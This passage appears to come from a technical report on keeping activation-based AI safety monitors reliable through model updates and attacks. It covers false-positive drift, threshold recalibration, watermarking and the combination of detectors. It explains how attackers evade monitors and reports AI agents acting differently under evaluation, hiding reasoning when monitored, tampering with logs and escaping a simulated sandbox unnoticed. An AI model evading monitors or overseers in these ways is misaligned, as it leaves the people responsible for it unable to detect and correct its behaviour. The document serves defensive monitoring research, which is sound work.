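Shire and Kim define a monitor as failing closed if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and as failing open if the rate falls by at least half. Ten cells failed closed and one failed open. The table shows a selection of the cells.

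| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruction-following | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo-2, base to first stage of instruction training | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Tulu-3, second to final stage of instruction training | 0.9 | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
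| Mistral-7B-Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The multipliers are averages over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, so the first is slightly higher than 15.12 divided by 1.01.

The last row shows the most dangerous result, because the probe lost half its detections and an operator would have noticed only that false alarms had become rarer. One case is little evidence of how often updates make a monitor fail open, but it shows that a monitor can get worse while raising fewer alarms.

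Eight of the first nine cells failed closed, compared with two of the other nine. Most updates in the first group turned a base model into an instruction-following one, while most in the second were between versions of instruction-following models. That may explain the difference, but Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups. The direction of the change also depended on the probe. With a variant that read only the last position of the prompt and used a reselected layer, two cells from the second group newly failed open.

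A small fine-tuning update can greatly increase a monitor's false-positive rate. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on a safety dataset for 25 steps, the rate at the worst layer reached 21 times its target. The same amount of training on general instructions raised it to 1.6 times the target. Training for more steps did not make the problem worse. In the safety runs, harmless prompts moved towards the harmful side of the probe, which fits the rise in false alarms. Each result comes from a single training run.

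Duan found large falls in AUROC after fine-tuning, while Shire and Kim found almost none and do not explain the difference. The choice of layer may account for part of it. Duan tested six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim's 18 cells use the layer that worked best before the update. At other layers, they saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106. They also trained each probe on 3,200 examples, while Duan used at most about 600.

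### How a shift and a stretch move the false-positive rate

A simple calculation explains most of the changes. Suppose that the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.326 then flags 1 percent of them. Now suppose that an update turns every score x into 1.2x + 0.5. A harmless prompt exceeds the unchanged threshold if

1.2x + 0.5 > 2.326, or x > 1.52

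which is true of 6.4 percent of them. The shift of 0.5 alone would have raised the rate to 3.4 percent, and the stretch alone to 2.6 percent.

The update doesn't change the AUROC, because it leaves all the scores in the same order. If harmful prompts originally scored 3 on average, also with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC is 0.983 before and after. The detection rate at the unchanged threshold rises from 75 to 93 percent, much as it did in the cells that failed closed. An update that turned x into 0.8x − 0.3 would instead lower the false-positive rate to 0.05 percent and the detection rate to 39 percent, again without changing the AUROC.

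Shire and Kim tested this explanation on real scores. For harmless prompts with average μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, they replaced each old score x with

μ₁ + (x − μ₀)·σ₁/σ₀

and counted how many of the results exceeded the threshold. They call this a two-moment model, since the average and standard deviation are based on the first two moments of a distribution. Before seeing any test scores for the second group of updates, they recorded their predictions about how well it would fit. Over several layers, this group gave 63 cells, and in 57 of them the calculated change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one. Allowing only for a shift reached that accuracy in 46.

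The fit was weaker in the 22 cells where the false-positive rate had clearly moved, which are the cells that matter most. The model came within a factor of 1.5 in 17 of them, and a shift alone did so in nine. The model also uses the new scores of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it explains, so it can explain a past change but cannot forecast one.

A monitor is more sensitive to updates of this kind when its false-positive target is low. With a 5 percent target, the threshold in the example would be 1.645, and the same update would raise the false-positive rate to 17 percent, which is 3.4 times the target instead of 6.4 times. In Shire and Kim's data, six of the 18 cells failed closed or open at a 5 percent target, compared with 11 at 1 percent.

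### Checking and re-setting the threshold

The false-positive rate depends only on fault-free cases, so a designer can check it without any new labels. They keep the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold T and run them through the updated model. Shire and Kim then estimate how far the rate has changed from the ratio

G = P(Z > (T − μ₁)/σ₁) / P(Z > (T − μ₀)/σ₀)

where Z follows a standard bell curve. In the example, G is 6.4 percent divided by 1 percent, or 6.4. A value of at least 2 or at most 0.5 raises a warning.

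They tested this check and three others on 156 cells from the first group of updates, covering many layers of each model. The table shows how often each check flagged a cell whose false-positive rate had changed by a factor of two or more, and how often it cleared the other cells.

| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or ended below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
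| Estimated ratio G | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any change in the distribution of scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Counting the prompts above the threshold works about as well as the formula and doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve. Both methods make mistakes, partly because a 1 percent threshold leaves only ten of 1,000 stored prompts above it. Comparing the two models' activations directly cannot replace either method. In the update from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, the false-positive rate tripled, but a standard measure of similarity stayed above 0.99 at every layer (1 means identical up to rotation and scale).

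If the rate has changed, the designer can choose a new threshold from the new scores of the same prompts. In the example, a threshold of 1.2 × 2.326 + 0.5, or 3.29, restores both the false-positive rate of 1 percent and the detection rate of 75 percent. In the nine cells of the first group, resetting the threshold brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Detection didn't always recover fully. For the worst Mistral-7B update, it was 35 percent after the reset, down from 40 percent before the update.

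Realignment is less reliable for this purpose. The false-positive rate remained off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cells with one way of fitting the matrix, and in six of the nine with another. A designer who realigns a probe therefore still has to measure the false-positive rate and probably adjust the threshold.

### A maintenance procedure

These results come from models with at most 9 billion weights and mostly from probes for harmful prompts, so the changes may be larger or smaller for a deception probe on a larger model. The procedure below uses only measurements that the designer can repeat.

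1. Before release, store the fault-free cases that set the threshold, with their full text, and a separate set of labelled faults. Record the length, language and type of task of each case.
2. After every change to the model's weights, numerical precision or prompt format, run the stored fault-free cases through the new version and count how many exceed the old threshold. With 1,000 cases and a 1 percent target, a count that moves from 10 to 20 or more, or to 5 or fewer, is a two-fold change.
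3. If the false-positive rate no longer fits the alarm budget, or has fallen sharply, re-set the threshold on those cases. The calibration sizes given earlier still apply if the designer wants 95 percent confidence.
4. Measure the detection rate on the labelled faults at the threshold now in use.
5. If detection is below a minimum fixed in advance, realign the probe, set the threshold again and repeat the measurement. If detection is still too low, retrain the probe on labelled activations from the new model and calibrate it as a new monitor.
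6. Between updates, have people check a random sample of recent cases, and compare alarm rates by length, language and task with those at release. If users have started sending a new kind of input, add examples of it to the stored cases.

The designer must also protect the stored cases from tampering, because anyone who can change them can move the threshold.

The minimum in the fifth step should be a detection rate, because a limit on AUROC can be too lenient. In the example, harmful prompts would score 4.1 on average after the update if they moved like the harmless ones. Suppose they average only 3.1, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The AUROC then falls from 0.983 to 0.937, which still meets both of Duan's criteria for a usable probe. But at the re-set threshold of 3.29, the probe detects only 44 percent of harmful prompts, down from 75 percent. The labelled set must be large enough to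 reveal such a loss. With 100 faults, a measured detection rate of 70 percent has a margin of error of about 9 points.

Shire and Kim could reuse the same prompts because their probes read only prompts. If a monitor reads the model's replies, the designer should have the updated model answer the stored prompts again, because its replies will differ from its predecessor's. The designer should also have people confirm that a sample of the new replies is fault-free.

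Labels for contextual falsehoods remain valid when the model changes, but labels for introspective falsehoods may not, because a denial that was a lie from the old model may be true from the new one. Before using introspective cases to measure detection, the designer has to establish the new model's beliefs, for instance by asking neutral questions.

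## Designing for an opponent who knows about the monitor

The maintenance procedure deals with changes that arise independently of the monitor, such as longer documents or a new version of the model. It offers less protection against an attacker, who can deliberately choose a fault that the monitor misses. Faults caused by wear or chance affect a component without a sensor only by coincidence.

An average error rate therefore no longer limits the risk. Kramár and colleagues' probe missed 2.4 percent of prompts built with known jailbreaks and 42.5 percent of disguised requests. If 95 percent of attacks were of the first kind and 5 percent of the second, the average miss rate would be

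0.95 × 2.4% + 0.05 × 42.5% = 4.4%

An attacker who learns of the weakness sends only disguised requests, and the miss rate rises to 42.5 percent although the probe hasn't changed. The designer should therefore look at the miss rate for the worst kind of attack tested. That rate is not an upper limit, because an attacker may find a kind that the probe misses more often.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of getting past the monitor, independently of the others, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But the attacker sets off an average of 19 alarms before the first success, so a service that suspends an account after a few alarms is much safer than one that only blocks the flagged replies.

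### Users, training and the model itself

Users can get past a monitor by rewording their requests until one goes undetected. If the training reward depends on the monitor's score, the model can also learn to evade the monitor, even if no one intends it.

The third source of pressure is a model that behaves differently when it thinks it is being observed. The monitor may still work, but the designer has tested it on behaviour that differs from the model's behaviour in use. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, found that in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

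A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the blogger peralice (2026), suggests that models sometimes act differently when they consider that they might be in a test. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor's rate barely moved, from 57 to 53 percent. The result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

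Activations can help show when a model treats a situation as a test and lets that shape a choice. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs of this in Mythos 5.2, and a judge model found them in 43 percent of audit transcripts. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this does not show how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. A designer who calibrates a monitor on staged tests has the same problem, and should include confirmed cases from real use wherever possible.

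### Attacks that no monitor can detect

Control engineers have worked out exactly when an attack on a linear system can escape detection. In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) assume an attacker who knows all the system's equations and its full state. An attack is undetectable if the measurements it produces could also have come from normal operation. An earlier paper, *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011), treats genuine failures as a special case of attacks, so a monitor that detected every attack would also detect every failure.

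The errors of 1 and 2 that cancelled in the two-sensor example are such an attack. When x = 3, they make the sensors show 4 and 8, just as the sensors would without errors if x were 4.

If we add a third sensor, y₃ = x, that the attacker can't reach, the readings are 4, 8 and 3, and the difference y₁ − y₃ is 1 instead of 0. To remain undetected, the attacker would have to add a, 2a and a to the three readings, which requires control of all three sensors. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that, for monitors that compare readings from a single instant, an undetectable attack on k sensors exists if and only if some normal change in the machine would move exactly k readings. In this example, any change in x moves all three.

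Detecting the attack is easier than identifying the compromised sensors. The readings 4, 8 and 3 also fit x = 4 with a third sensor that reads 1 too low. The earlier fault signature matrix assigns this pattern to sensor 3, so the monitor would flag the only sensor that was not compromised. Three sensors are enough to identify one compromised sensor but not two.

Nobody has equations from which to derive such a result for deception or hallucination. But the earlier limit based on total variation still applies, because it holds for any signal. Faults that occur by chance may or may not resemble normal operation, but an opponent can choose among all the faults that serve their purpose, and will prefer one whose signals are distributed almost like those of fault-free cases.

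The third sensor helps only because the attacker can't alter it. A second probe on the same layer adds little protection, since anything that changes the activations affects both probes. A separate observer model is more independent, although it still reads text that the attacker may have written. A log of an agent's actions is more independent still if the agent can't edit it. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with their own logs.

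### Injecting a signal and checking the response

The monitors described so far only read signals. In active detection, the operator also changes the input and checks whether the machine responds as it should. Engineers developed this method partly to detect replay attacks, in which an attacker records normal sensor readings and plays them back while damaging the machine.

In the two-sensor example, suppose that the operator secretly raises x by 0.5. Real readings would rise by 0.5 and 1, while a recording would stay the same. In practice, the operator adds a small random signal, called a watermark, to the controls and tests whether the readings correlate with it. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) explains that the watermark must be private so that a dishonest sensor can't separate it from ordinary noise, and must either pass it on in its readings or be exposed. The watermark also disturbs the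 machine, so Liu, Yan and colleagues choose it to balance control performance against detection (*An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, 2018).

Watermarks don't catch every attack. If the attacker adds 1 and 2 to live readings instead of replaying old ones, the operator's change moves the readings from 4 and 8 to 4.5 and 9. These readings still satisfy the parity relation and show the expected response. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that this holds generally for linear systems. The effects of the attack and the watermark simply add, so the response to the watermark is unchanged and an undetectable attack remains undetectable. Active detection therefore works against attackers with limited knowledge or access, but not against the all-knowing attacker of the theorem.

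### Follow-up questions as active detection

Hollinsworth and colleagues' follow-up questions resemble a watermark in that the operator adds an input and measures the response. The operator writes both answers, so the model can't avoid the contrast score by wording its own answer carefully. The operator can also put the question to a copy of the conversation, which takes extra compute but doesn't disturb the task.

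*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) provides some support for asking the model a question about the input and probing the activations that follow. It recommends this method when compute is available, because such probes need less training data and generalise well. The proof that active detection adds nothing in the worst case doesn't apply to a transformer, because a transformer is nonlinear and a question could bring out information that was not readable before.

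The analogy is weakest on secrecy, because a watermark works only if the opponent can't predict it, and a monitor usually uses the same question each time. Engineers can also work out the expected response to a watermark from the machine's equations, while a probe learns it from examples. Drawing each question at random from a private set would make the monitor more like a watermark. On SHADE-Arena, the wording hardly affected detection for large models, so varying the question might not reduce detection much there, but nobody has shown that it makes the monitor harder to fool.

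Activation watermarking makes fuller use of secrecy. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, draw a random direction from a secret key and fine-tune the model so that its activations move towards that direction when a reply breaks a policy, and away from it otherwise. The monitor measures the angle between the activations and the secret direction. In fault detection terms, the operator chooses how a fault affects the measurements instead of having to discover it.

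An attacker who knows the whole method can build a copy of the monitor with a different key. But the keys are random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions, so they are almost perpendicular, and evading the copy is little evidence that an attack will evade the real monitor. Changing the key cannot fix gaps in the fine-tuning, so the model may fail to mark a kind of harmful reply it was not taught to mark.

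### Activation monitors and text monitors under attack

*Activation Monitoring*, an early comparison from 2024, found that simple probes on activations were about as accurate as strong text classifiers and held up better under attack, however much access the attacker had. The two kinds of monitor also made uncorrelated errors.

Later results are more mixed. Aremu and colleagues compared four monitors on four published families of jailbreaks, all created without knowledge of the monitors. They set each monitor's threshold to give a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies that each monitor missed.

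| Monitor | Reads | Best family | Worst family | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3 | Text | 64 | 90 | 76 |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 39 | 88 | 66 |
| Ordinary probe | Activations | 33 | 86 | 64 |
| Activation watermark | Activations | 34 | 68 | 54 |

On average, the ordinary probe only slightly outperformed the better text monitor. When attackers could test their prompts against a copy of the monitor, they evaded each of the first three monitors at least 79 percent of the time. The watermark cut that evasion rate by more than half.

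This is good evidence for keeping part of a monitor secret, with two reservations. The probe used the same training data and layers as the watermark, but only the watermark involved fine-tuning the model, so some of the gain may come from the fine-tuning rather than the key. The attackers also received no feedback from the deployed monitor. In a live service, a refusal or a suspended account would give them some.

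*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) finds no advantage in monitoring activations once harmful prompts are reworded. On familiar prompts, the activation monitors had an AUROC of at least 0.998. On reworded harmful prompts, a linear probe did better than a classifier based on word frequencies, but no better than one based on sentence embeddings (vectors from a separate text model). At the same false-alarm rate, the probe caught 31 percent of the harmful prompts and the embedding classifier caught 33 percent, about as many as the monitored model refused by itself.

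These experiments concern harmful requests from users, where the evidence is usually in the text. Activations can add more information when a model conceals something, but the evidence for robustness is no better in that case. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that access to hidden states did not seem to help detect deception on unfamiliar data, plausibly because it let the probes specialise in the deception in their training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did transfer to sabotage, perhaps because their training data were broader, but the sabotaging agents were not trying to fool a probe.

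### Institutional assessments in 2026

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight*, a report AISI published in May 2026, and identified more than twenty ways current oversight could degrade. In a summary, Taylor describes methods that read a model's internals as a "promising backstop" but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. By then, developers had begun to use linear probes in live services, while the more advanced methods remained experimental.

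By December, AISI had tested newer models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected. Without writing down any reasoning, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes.

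In another test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, which restricts what they can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all runs. The test used a pre-release version of the model without its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

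In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI predict that the trend will continue, with models becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent, but the researchers call their two measures imperfect proxies.

This strengthens the case for activation monitors, since reasoning that a model doesn't write down can leave traces only in its activations. But these findings come from monitors of text and actions, so they don't show that activations will stay readable. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists internal representations that people can interpret among the properties that may not last.

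### Keeping the monitor out of the training reward

*Loss of Oversight* recommends that developers keep their most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so they remain an independent check. If training rewards a low monitor score, a falling score could mean that the fault has become rarer or that the monitor has stopped detecting it, and there is no way to tell which from the score alone. Choosing among finished models by their monitor scores creates the same problem to a lesser degree.

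The rule has a drawback, because a good detector is also useful for training the model. Prasad and colleagues' system, for example, used probes to grade the model's corrections during training. A developer who wants to do this needs a separate monitor, left out of training, to confirm the improvement. That monitor must also be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the detector used for training.

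FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that ordinary training puts less pressure on activations than on text, because rewards usually depend on a model's outputs and suppressing an internal representation tends to damage the abilities that rely on it. This gives us reason to expect a probe to keep working after training that doesn't use it, but it doesn't justify including the probe in the reward.

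Developers can also train for monitorability without a monitor or labels. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model for written reasoning that is informative about its output. This improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. In models without that problem, both text monitors and probes became better at predicting unsafe replies.

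### Holding some detectors back

An opponent can't test an attack against a detector they don't have, and the watermark results suggest how much this can matter. The designer can also use a detector held in reserve to check the one in daily use. If the daily detector raises fewer alarms while the reserve detector still finds faults, the daily detector has probably weakened.

Hiding a detector also carries risks. Outsiders can't examine it for errors or unfair treatment, and users may object, as Anthropic found when it had to make its hidden fallback visible. The secret can also leak, which may leave a detector that relied on it nearly useless. Aremu and colleagues reduce both problems by publishing the method and hiding only the key. The operator can replace the key, but must then fine-tune the model again. A reserve detector reveals something about itself each time it blocks a reply, so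 it is better suited to logging cases for later review.

### Combining detectors whose errors differ

Suppose two monitors each miss 20 of 100 equally common kinds of attack. If their misses are independent, about four kinds get past both, so adding the second monitor cuts the miss rate from 20 to about 4 percent. If they miss the same 20, the second monitor adds nothing. Even when the misses are independent, the gain is smaller against an opponent, because someone who finds one of the four remaining kinds can use it every time. The second monitor makes such an attack harder to find but no less effective once found.

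The designer therefore needs to know which attacks get past both monitors, and a low average correlation between their errors doesn't show this. Probes and embedding classifiers score similarly on rewritten prompts, which suggests they may miss the same attacks, although two monitors can each catch a third of the attacks without catching the same ones. Testers should attack the combination, as they did with Cunningham and colleagues' cascade of a probe and a text classifier.

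Each extra monitor also adds false alarms. If either of two monitors can raise the alarm, the designer must divide the false-alarm cap between them, as with repeated checks in one task, and this lowers both detection rates. Requiring a majority of three monitors would reduce false alarms, but it fails as the three sensors did if an opponent can fool two related monitors, because those two outvote the independent one. An alarm from the most independent monitor should at least trigger a second check, even when the others find nothing.
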